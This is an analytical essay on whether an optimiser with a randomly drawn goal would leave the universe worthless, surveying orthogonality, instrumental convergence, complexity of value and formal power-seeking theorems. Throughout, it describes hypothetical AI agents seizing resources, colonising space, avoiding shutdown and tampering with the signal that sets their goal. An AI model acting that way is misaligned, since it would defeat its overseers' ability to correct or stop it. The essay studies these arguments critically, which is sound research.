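# Would an optimiser with a random utility function make the universe worthless?

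## The claim and the terms it uses

Several writers on AI risk hold that a superintelligent agent with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly fill the reachable universe with things of no value. "Superintelligent" here means far better than any human at finding ways to reach a goal, and the reachable universe is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, in which paperclips stand for any product that nearly everyone would find pointless. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the machine a score to maximise, which rises with the number of paperclips in existence and the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The machine bears nobody any ill will. It does science because better physics means more paperclips, and it colonises other galaxies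 for matter to turn into paperclips.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An optimiser is a system that reliably steers the world towards outcomes that its utility function ranks high. When it can't be sure what an action will lead to, it averages the numbers for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. This is called maximising expected utility. Whether real machines would behave this way is a separate question. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out a short argument that we should expect highly capable general AI systems to act as if they maximised expected utility. The claim about random goals assumes a single agent that does so, with one fixed utility function and enough power to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

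An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with the final ones. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls final goals an agent's "raison d'etre" and says the agent fits everything else it does to them. For the paperclip maximiser, steel, electricity and its own survival are all instrumental, and it would give up any of them if it found a better way to make paperclips. The distinction matters because much of what people prize in a civilisation, such as research, trade and exploration, could appear in the machine's plans as a means and disappear once it was no longer useful.

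### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals: an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Most final goals give an agent reason to take control of all the matter and energy it can reach.
3. Very few final goals have a best outcome that contains much of value.
4. So a superintelligence with a goal drawn at random would almost surely leave a worthless universe.

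The first premise is usually called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any final goal could belong to a stupid agent or a brilliant one. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

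Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that somebody could work out how to pursue, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect in its thinking. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should find it no harder. The thesis doesn't cover goals that no payment would help anyone achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

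This claim is about which agents could exist, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the usual arguments show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is impossible. The objection is fair, but it barely affects the claim about random goals, which specifies the probabilities separately by calling the goals random. It is a more serious problem for anyone who infers from "a random goal would be terrible" that "the goal of the first superintelligence will be terrible", since nothing so far connects that superintelligence's goal to a random one.

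The idea behind the second premise is called instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's version, some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to acquire more matter, because it can use the matter to build more computers. Bostrom adds that once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it needs only one successful launch to colonise a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit from the extra matter would justify the launch.

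Bostrom makes his claim about "a wide range" of goals, but the argument needs "most" goals, and "most" means little until someone specifies how the goals are drawn. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses the word "most" but gives no probability rule. It also grants that an agent could have a final preference against doing any particular thing, which would include grabbing resources. Bostrom allows exceptions too: an agent that needs too many resources for space travel may not gain enough from expanding, and one that starts late may find that its rivals have taken everything.

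The third premise rests on complexity of value, the thesis that what is good has no short description. Yudkowsky explains in *Complexity of value* why orthogonality alone would not be enough. If goodness could be described almost as briefly as a diamond, paperclip maximisers would still be possible. But a machine that did good would also be easy to specify, and a random draw that favoured short descriptions might pick one fairly often.

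Yudkowsky's main evidence is a list that the philosopher William Frankena compiled of things many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, fair distribution, freedom and adventure. People often try to shorten such a list by treating one item as a means to another, for example by saying that freedom matters because free people are happier. Yudkowsky replies that this works only for an agent with little power. A weak happiness optimiser might well add some freedom, but a very powerful one would find a more direct method, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would be lost.

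He also offers a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings of symbols than long ones, so most long strings have no shorter description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true, but the actual share is far smaller, about one in a trillion trillion, because ten bytes are eighty bits. The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how it applies to ethics, because human values were not generated at random. Yudkowsky mentions that a quite simple program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species close enough to humanity. He sets this aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard whole intelligent species on the way. So the thesis, as he states it, is about goals that somebody could acceptably write down and use, and he grants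 that nobody can settle it for good without first settling what goodness is. Value fragility is the related idea that even a slightly wrong description of the good would lose most of the value.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* attacks the first premise, arguing that a mind able to discover mathematical truths would discover moral truths too. Others challenge the second premise because they doubt that a typical random goal rewards expansion at all. The computer scientist Venkat Arun questions the third. He suggests that machines built to make paperclips might form lasting partnerships and communities, much as evolution produced friendship and music while selecting only for reproduction, but he thinks the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the original objective. Still others accept the whole argument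 about random goals but deny that it applies to any real case. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the comparison with powered flight, which is common because engineers aimed for it, even though very few ways of shaping a piece of metal produce a flying machine.

### What "worthless" can mean

The conclusion depends a good deal on what "worthless" means. In the mildest sense, a future is worthless if it holds only a tiny share of the value that the reachable universe could have held. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) count an existential catastrophe as a future of near-zero value and measure other futures against the best feasible one. They place that best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "near-best" if it reaches at least 90% of that value.

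A tiny fraction of the best possible future could still hold a lot of value. Suppose the best use of the reachable universe would hold 10²⁴ times as much value as Earth holds today. A future that captured one billionth of that would be an almost total loss compared with the best, but it would still hold as much value as 10¹⁵ Earths. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against hearing "a small fraction of the best" as "barren". He points out that our own world, even without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

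The size of the share also depends on one's theory of value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* separates "easygoing" views, on which a wide range of futures come close to the best, from "fussy" views, on which few do. If value behaves like a product of many factors, a very low score on any one of them greatly reduces the value of the whole future, even if the others score well. People with easygoing and fussy views could disagree about whether the same middling galactic civilisation was nearly ideal or nearly worthless.

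A harsher sense of "worthless" is "no better than an empty universe". Most people picture this when they think of galaxies of paperclips, with nobody there to enjoy or suffer anything. An even harsher sense is "worse than an empty universe", which would require something bad to exist, most obviously suffering.

Even the plain paperclip case doesn't clearly fit just one of these. The online discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* opens with a choice in which all life in the solar system dies, and the only question is whether an intelligent paperclip-making AI dies too. One participant argued that the machine could do tolerably well under several theories of welfare. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, for instance, the machine gets paperclips. Another replied that unfulfilled wishes should then count against it, and that a machine which also wanted paperclips in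 places it could never reach might have negative welfare overall. Several preferred to let the machine die because it would stop life from evolving again. Their reason depends on the alternative being a universe that is only empty for now, rather than on the machine's welfare, and one participant remarked that a universe that stays sterile makes for a cleaner comparison.

Taken at face value, the three premises support only the mildest sense, because they imply only that a random goal would almost always miss the best outcomes. To conclude that the result would be "no better than empty", one must also assume that the other outcomes contain nothing good, even by accident, and to conclude that it would be "worse than empty", one must argue that they contain something bad.

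### Where the claim came from, and what "random" can mean

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that any future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expected readers to find this narrow-minded, and he spends much of the essay answering them. He judges worth by what he and others call cosmopolitan value, which welcomes strange minds and ways of life as well as human ones. He writes that if things go right, the future will be a galaxy of beings with pleasures and projects that no human could follow. But he claims that such a galaxy would not come about by itself. Good things appear because some agent values them and acts to produce them, and the wish for a varied, surprising universe is itself a value that human brains happen to contain and a paperclip maximiser lacks.

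That claim covers every future that human values do not shape, including one run by an alien species or by a machine with nearly the right goal. MIRI's 2013 summary makes a narrower claim, that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, later defined a random utility function as one that a simple probability rule selects from the space of compact formal specifications. Its example is a draw from all computer programs that assign scores to outcomes, with shorter programs more likely than longer ones. The entry restates complexity of value in these terms, as the claim that the best outcome the function's owner could attain has, with very high probability, "near-null goodness".

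The same entry warns against two other readings of "random". In the first, every distinguishable outcome gets its own independent random score between 0 and 1. No one could optimise for such a function, even if paid to, so it falls outside the orthogonality thesis and Arbital excludes it. In the second, the goal is that of an agent picked at random from all those that actually exist anywhere.

The answer need not be the same for all three. Complexity of value is a thesis about description length, so it bears most directly on the draw from compact specifications. Independent scores have no compact description, and it is unclear what the best outcome would look like or whether an agent would need to expand beyond where it started to bring it about. Agents that actually exist got their goals from some process, and that process shaped the goals. Bostrom observes that an alien, because it evolved,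 might well care about food, injury and the protection of its offspring, and if it came from a social species, about loyalty and free-riders too. He adds that an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

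## A goal drawn at random from all short programs

The claim about random goals is strongest when the goal is drawn, as Arbital proposes, from computer programs that score outcomes. The chance of drawing a program U is 2^(−K(U)), where K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same results. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

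This way of assigning probabilities is known as the universal prior, and its formula can be understood through coin tosses. If you choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, and stop once the bits make a complete program, any particular ten-bit program turns up about once in 1,024 attempts. Every extra bit halves the chance. No complete program may also be the beginning of a longer one, or it would be unclear when to stop. Nobody can work out the exact odds for every goal, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job, but the definition is precise enough for rough estimates.

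Arbital suggests several amendments to the draw. Some programs run forever and never return a score, so one might throw out any program that exceeds a time limit. A more serious problem is that extremely simple programs get almost all of the probability. One of these returns zero for every outcome. An agent with that goal would have no preferences, so it would have no reason to take over the galaxy or even get in anyone's way. Without an amendment, a random goal might quite often be harmless, so the claim depends on moving probability towards programs long enough to express a real preference. Arbital doesn't say how far to move it. One could also keep only the goals that an agent could feasibly pursue, which rules out independent random scores.

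### Counting the bits

Suppose that a goal leads to a good future only if its program contains 100 particular bits, and that the rest can be anything. The chance of drawing such a goal is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. With 1,000 particular bits, the chance is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

These chances stay tiny if the assumptions change a little. If a million different 100-bit passages would each do the job, the chance rises by a factor of a million, to about 10⁻²⁴. If we take the probability away from trivial programs by drawing evenly from all programs 10,000 bits long, the required passage could start at any of nearly 10,000 places, which brings the chance to about 10⁻²⁶. Excluding goals that nobody could pursue raises the chance only in proportion to how many it excludes. If it removed all but one in a million of the bad goals and none of the good ones, the chance would again be about 10⁻²⁴.

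Nobody has measured how many bits a good future requires. Yudkowsky often uses 1,000 bytes, which is 8,000 bits and would give odds of about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸, but he offers it as an illustration. He expects the number to be large because each attempt to describe a good future needs further correction. He imagines a programmer trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human living in a simulation. The programmer says that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. None of the programmer's corrections follows from the earlier ones, so each makes the description longer.

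The argument works with far fewer than 8,000 bits. A requirement of 20 bits would put the chance of a good goal at about one in a million, and the chance would exceed 1% only if the requirement were six bits or fewer. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires showing that good futures take very few bits to specify, or that bits are the wrong thing to count.

### Why the best outcome is often one thing repeated

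Many short goals are additive, which means that the program scores each part of the universe separately and adds up the scores. The best plan for an additive goal is to find the pattern that scores most per unit of resource and copy it everywhere. Suppose one pattern scores 3 points and uses one kilogram of matter, while another scores 5 points and uses two kilograms. The second pattern scores more per copy but only 2.5 points per kilogram, so an agent with a million kilograms does best by making a million copies of the first, for 3 million points. Writers on AI risk call the result "tiling".

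A short program can't list what should go in each galaxy, so it will usually apply one test over and over. But some goals would reward variety. If a goal counts how many different patterns exist, a second copy of anything adds nothing, and the best outcome would be something like a collection of every possible string of bits, up to whatever length the available matter allowed. Almost all of those strings would be gibberish. Other goals could score a pattern by how it fits with its neighbours, and short rules can generate very intricate designs. However, variety and intricacy are not enough to make an outcome good.

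### From naming the good to producing it

So far the count has covered only goals that describe the good. But the outcome that best satisfies a goal might be good by coincidence, even if the goal doesn't mention anything people value. An older wiki summary of Yudkowsky's thesis argues that a random AI is highly unlikely to maximise human values because they have high Kolmogorov complexity. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that people would dislike what the AI produced.

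In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs an argument that might close the gap. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may usually rank a few familiar options the same way, but extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger set of options, where the rankings may no longer match. If they don't, being the best outcome by the wrong goal is no evidence of how good an outcome really is, so one should expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are dull. Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight. The reasoning is simpler when the goal is random, because there is no agreement with the right goal to begin with. It still has a weakness, because the best outcome for a short program is usually far more orderly than a random arrangement of matter, so the average over random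 arrangements may be a poor guide to its value.

Description length allows a tighter argument. If a goal is 100 bits long, its best outcome also has a short description: "whichever attainable outcome scores highest on this program". Given the laws of physics and the present state of the universe, a computer with unlimited time could find that outcome by trying every possibility. So the outcome takes about 100 bits to describe, plus a fixed number of bits for the search instructions. If every good outcome takes far more than that, no 100-bit goal will lead to one. Averaged over goals of all lengths, the chance of getting a good outcome is at most a fixed multiple of the chance that a random program would describe one directly.

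This deals with coincidence, but only by changing the assumption. Complexity of value is a thesis about how long a description of the *goal* must be. The tighter argument also needs good *outcomes* to have long descriptions, given the laws of physics and the present state of the world, and the two lengths can differ. Human beings, for example, arose from undirected physical processes. Yudkowsky concedes, in his caveat about re-running evolution, that a short program could in principle arrive at human values.

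One such goal is "run every possible program, shortest first, for as long as possible", which might take only a few dozen bits to specify. Some of these programs would simulate evolving creatures, but they would share the computer with an immense amount of other activity, most of it pointless and some of it perhaps horrible. If simulated lives count, the outcome would contain something of value, but probably far less than the best possible use of the same matter.

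### Simple goals that call for computers or agents

A draw that gives more probability to short goals will produce some of them fairly often, and a critic could hope that a few would lead somewhere interesting. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives calculating digits of pi as an example of a goal that would be relatively easy to program. An optimiser with that goal would fill space with computers. Knowledge might have a short description too. Yudkowsky argues that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which might contain little more than a preference for hypotheses that are simple and for hypotheses that match the evidence. He denies that ethics has such a core. If he is right about both, a random draw is much more likely to produce an optimiser that values truth than one that values goodness.

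The best way to satisfy a short definition is usually to make whatever meets it with the fewest resources. Suppose a goal rewards the number of agents in existence, and counts as an agent anything that adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The tiny learning algorithms from Yudkowsky's example would qualify, so an optimiser would have no reason to make anything larger. Goals about knowledge have similar shortcuts. Yudkowsky mentions the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to getting better at compressing what one perceives. A powerful agent could do this by producing endless scrambled data and then revealing to itself the short rule that unscrambles it, without studying the world.

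So an optimiser with one of these goals might well fill the universe with computation. Whether enough computation would contain minds by accident is a separate question. The optimiser would not produce research or society in any familiar form unless that happened to be the most efficient way to raise its score.

### A different programming language

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. A critic could therefore invent a language in which the single bit 0 stands for a full and correct account of the good, and half of all draws would pick it.

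The universal prior is usually used for prediction, where evidence makes up for an odd choice of language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the choice matters only for short sequences of data and stops affecting predictions as the sequence grows. A goal drawn once and never revised gets no such correction. A closer comparison is AIXI, a theoretical agent that puts a universal prior on the environments it might be in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a prior under which AIXI with a finite lifetime is indifferent between all its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration can help such an agent recover, but exploration would not change a randomly drawn goal.

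One reply is to allow only languages that have a short translator into some standard language. If the translator takes 100 bits, a change of language can raise the chance of a given goal by a factor of at most about 10³⁰. That is enough to cancel the 100-bit calculation, but the 1,000-bit calculation would still give odds of about 10⁻²⁷¹. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a rule like this for AIXI and objects that it only pushes the choice back to the standard language. The objection is correct. The limit also guarantees very little for everyday programming languages, because a translator between two of them usually takes far more than 1,000 bits.

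The better reply is that a perfect goal is one bit long in the critic's language only because somebody worked out what the good is and built it into the language beforehand. A language made for arithmetic and loops is very unlikely to contain the same information by chance. English would make a good goal much more likely, since it has short words for love and friendship, but those words pick out the right things only because English speakers already know what they mean.

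### Pointing at human wishes

The description-length argument took the present state of the universe as given, and that includes people, so a goal could refer to them instead of listing what they value. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* does this in one line by defining the utility of a world as how good the author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The details of those values are in the author's brain, so the goal doesn't have to contain them.

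Christiano (2012) tried to write down a goal of this kind precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal as making a mathematical model of a human brain, specifying an environment where it can spend centuries thinking about the good, and adopting whatever utility function it comes up with. The definition is like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but extremely hard to calculate. As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

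Complexity of value allows for a short program that points to human values instead of spelling them out. Yudkowsky says only that there is no "simple and non-meta solution", and he counts learning values from people as a meta solution. In his 2017 Arbital page *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, he accepts that the complexity of human values must in some sense be inside human brains, and that a simple rule for extracting a goal from them could exist. He adds that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory rule, even in principle. One obstacle is that an AI whose goal depends on whether a signal reads 1 or 2 has a reason to tamper with the signal and give itself the easier goal.

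One way to specify a person is to describe the whole universe and then say where to look. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, worries that this may be the shortest way if the universe has a short description. The chance that a random draw specifies a person this way then depends mainly on how many bits the location takes. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so picking out one cubic metre at one particular second takes about 325 bits. A random draw would get them all right with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸, which is far higher than the probability for 8,000 bits but still negligible.

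A goal could avoid coordinates by referring to "whoever built this machine", but then it needs a definition of building and a way to find the builders' wishes. Bostrom's Hail Mary approach, in which an AI follows the lead of hypothetical alien AIs whose values might be friendlier than its own, has the same problem. In an early version, the AI copies whatever the aliens build. If it can't make exact copies, it needs a measure of similarity by which a small human is closer to a large human than a cylinder of the large human's size and mass is. In a later version, the AI follows the instructions that the aliens would send if asked. This requires a way to detect agents in its model of the world and to specify what they would say in a situation that never happens.

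Even a pointer to the right people might not correctly specify what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function is compatible with everything the person does, given a suitable planner. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because in any reasonable language the simplest explanations include absurd ones. For example, the person might want nothing and act as they do anyway, or want exactly whatever they do at each moment. In another explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, all the person's wants are reversed and the planner's mistakes exactly cancel the reversal. Choosing correctly requires assumptions about how people reason, which observation alone can't supply. Mindermann and Armstrong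 expect simple assumptions to be enough, so these may not add many bits to the program.

Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function adds only a few bits to its program, so any goal and its exact opposite have similar probabilities. If short pointers gave a random draw a real chance of producing the goal "do what these people want", they would give it a similar chance of producing "do what these people most want to avoid". Pointers would then make both wonderful and dreadful futures more likely. They matter much more for designing an AI's goal than for drawing one at random, because a designer can choose which of the two goals to write down. We can't use the universal prior to determine whether training an AI is closer to designing its goal or drawing it at random, because that depends on real systems.

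### What the count assumes about value

Yudkowsky argues from a long and varied list of human values, but the calculation also works for much simpler theories. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, still has to define pleasure. If the definition took 50 bits, the chance of drawing that goal would be about 10⁻¹⁵. A person with many values might also find that most of them are easy to satisfy, and that only one or two would benefit from another billion galaxies. The best use of the universe by that person's standards could then be fairly simple, and a random goal would need fewer bits to match it, though probably still more than 20.

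The conclusion fails if good things are nearly everywhere, as some theories of value imply. If any orderly pattern has value, tiling the universe with one creates value. If all computation has value, so does calculating pi. If it is good whenever any agent gets what it wants, a successful optimiser does some good whatever its goal is. Few people hold such views in their pure form, but the bit count gives no reason to reject them, because it is only an estimate of how often a random goal would meet a standard of value that has already been chosen.

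The answer also depends on what "worthless" means. Specifying a goal that gets within 90% of the best possible future plausibly takes many more bits than specifying one that produces a little value somewhere. Unless value is extremely easy to specify, the case is therefore very strong that a random goal would leave the universe with almost none of the value it could have held. The case is weaker that the universe would be no better than an empty one, since a goal that takes few bits to write might still create something of slight value along the way.

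## Random scores for every outcome, and whether the optimiser would expand

An optimiser with a pointless goal would waste very little of the universe if it never left its home planet. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, as Bostrom did in 2012, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, and nearly all resources are beyond Earth. Their arguments were informal, and later writers looked for proofs. Most of them gave every outcome its own random score, with no outcome favoured in advance, instead of drawing goals from short programs. Such goals are much easier to analyse mathematically.

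### One end state against three

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, where it stays for good. Right leads to a fork from which it can choose any of three end states. Each of the four gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, and only the end state counts. The highest score is equally likely to fall on any of the four, and three of them are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4. With 999 end states on the right, the probability would be 99.9%. The agent's preferred end state is usually on the right because most end states are there, not because the agent values having options.

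The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 5 and 90, can be assigned in 24 ways. The 90 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of count into theorems. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. The paper also defines "most" exactly, by shuffling a reward function's scores among the states in every possible way. Most reward functions favour going right if, whichever reward function you start from, at least as many shuffles favour right as left.

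The proof uses symmetry. Suppose that everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the scores of the matching states produces one that makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left. If the right also offers something extra that would be best for some goals, the two numbers are sometimes unequal, with more reward functions favouring right.

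One version of the theorem holds however much the agent discounts future rewards, but it needs a close match between the two sets of options. Another version, which is easier to apply, concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state or cycle of states where it ends up matters. For any single state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions rank some other long-run outcome higher. Being switched off is one such state, so agents of this kind tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions make it best not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

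These results apply to an agent that sees the whole state of a finite world and acts perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal, and they consider a range of other ways of making decisions. The original theorems also don't cover gathering resources, which is a bigger gap for the question of expansion. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that barely discount the future would tend to accumulate resources.

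"Power" also has a technical meaning here, roughly the best score the agent can attain from a state, averaged over many reward functions. The action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most of those functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. An option can be better on average and still worse in most cases, just as a lottery ticket can be worth more than a pound on average but pay less than a pound nine times out of ten.

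The theorems have a more serious limit when the goal is drawn from short programs. They count every shuffle of the scores equally, even though some shuffles are far more likely to be drawn than others. "Count the paperclips", for example, is far more likely to come up than the same scores assigned at random to the same outcomes. So even if most shuffles favour going right, goals that favour going left could in principle have most of the probability. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. There is no obvious reason for short goals to favour staying at home, but the theorems don't rule it out.

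### Scores for whole histories

A goal can score whole histories, meaning complete records of what happened and what the agent did at every step, rather than only final outcomes. The AI researcher Rohin Shah relies on goals over histories in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. A coherence argument tries to show that if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, some other strategy beats the one it follows. Shah argues that maximising expected utility rules out very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains the argument that whatever an agent does, even if it only twitches, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other.

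The advantage of going right can disappear when the random scores are assigned to histories. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right at each of ten steps, and both actions are always available. Half of the 1,024 possible histories begin with left. If each history has an independent random score, the best one begins with left half the time, even if left leads to an empty room and right leads to control of a planet. The same holds at every later step, so the agent's behaviour would look like a series of coin tosses.

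This depends on every first action leading to equally many histories. If going left switches the agent off, only one history begins that way, and the best history begins with right about 99.8% of the time. It also depends on what makes two histories different. If a history records only which buttons the agent pressed, an agent that settles a galaxy has no more histories to choose from than one that stays in a basement and presses buttons for just as long. But if a history also records how matter is arranged, controlling more matter makes more histories possible. An agent that can set 20 switches can choose from about a thousand times as many arrangements as one that can set 10, so random scores again favour expansion.

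The usual reply to Shah's argument is that no agent could pursue such a goal. With 300 two-way choices there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nothing could store the table of scores. The agent also couldn't search efficiently, because the score of one history gives no information about the score of any other. This is why Arbital leaves independent random scores out of its claim.

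The reply is right about independent scores, but some goals about histories have very short descriptions, such as "alternate left and right for ever". An agent with that goal would not build a spaceship, because any action towards building one would break the pattern. A random draw from short programs can produce goals like this, though their share of the probability is unknown. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* answers Shah by arguing that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. That may matter for an agent whose preferences are still settling, but not for one whose goal is fixed from the start.

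### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives every possible world a random score for how well it satisfies her. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He describes worlds in enough detail that two different acts never lead to the same one, because he doesn't want to rule out that Sia cares about the acts themselves. For example, a Sia who loves calculating pi might dislike interrupting her work to take humanity apart for its atoms.

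In a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing every power station on Earth or leaving them alone. With three or more acts, Sia is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is worth the score of that one world, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to any of 100 worlds is worth the average of their scores, which will usually be close to the middle, so it seldom comes top. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

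For decisions made in stages, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards acts that allow more choices later, because, as in the left-and-right example, more plans begin with such acts. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. If Sia enhanced her own mind, she might leave more to chance, since she can't tell what she would choose afterwards. If she is disruptive, her survival might also make the future less predictable than her death would. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that the bias towards later choices and the bias against leaving things to chance can favour opposite acts, and that he had no idea which would be stronger. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require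 an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow makes the strong assumption that the scores are independent. Two worlds that differ by a single paperclip get unrelated scores, although almost any goal an agent could pursue would score them nearly the same. His random desires therefore have the same problem as random scores for histories. Also, even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, she may be much more likely to take one first step than another. If 90 out of 100 plans begin by building a power station, and each plan is equally likely to be best, Sia builds the power station 90% of the time. Whether plans that use more resources are more numerous depends on the decision she faces, and Gallow's model doesn't give a general answer.

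He has another objection that doesn't depend on how the scores work. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, he says, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* likewise separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and finds that the existing accounts don't lead to the alarming conclusion.

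Gallow argues that saying a superintelligence could acquire resources at low cost already assumes something about its desires, because a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want. That is true, but for many goals the costs are easy to work out. A paperclip maximiser that builds a probe gives up the paperclips it could have made from the same metal and energy, but a probe that reaches another star would let it make many times more. The objection is stronger where the agent would probably fail, or where it cares about what it does along the way.

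### How much power is worth having

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's situation. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the world into regions and have the agent move resources between them under fixed rules. This is a lot like colonising space, but a result that depends on those rules can't show much about "a wide range of situations".

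Tarsney represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries it could bring about. A lottery gives a probability for each possible final outcome. His random utility functions favour no outcome in advance and rule none out, and the agent must care about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the scores for different outcomes are independent. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, because the agent can take its favourite lottery from the smaller range and shift a little probability towards an outcome it likes better.

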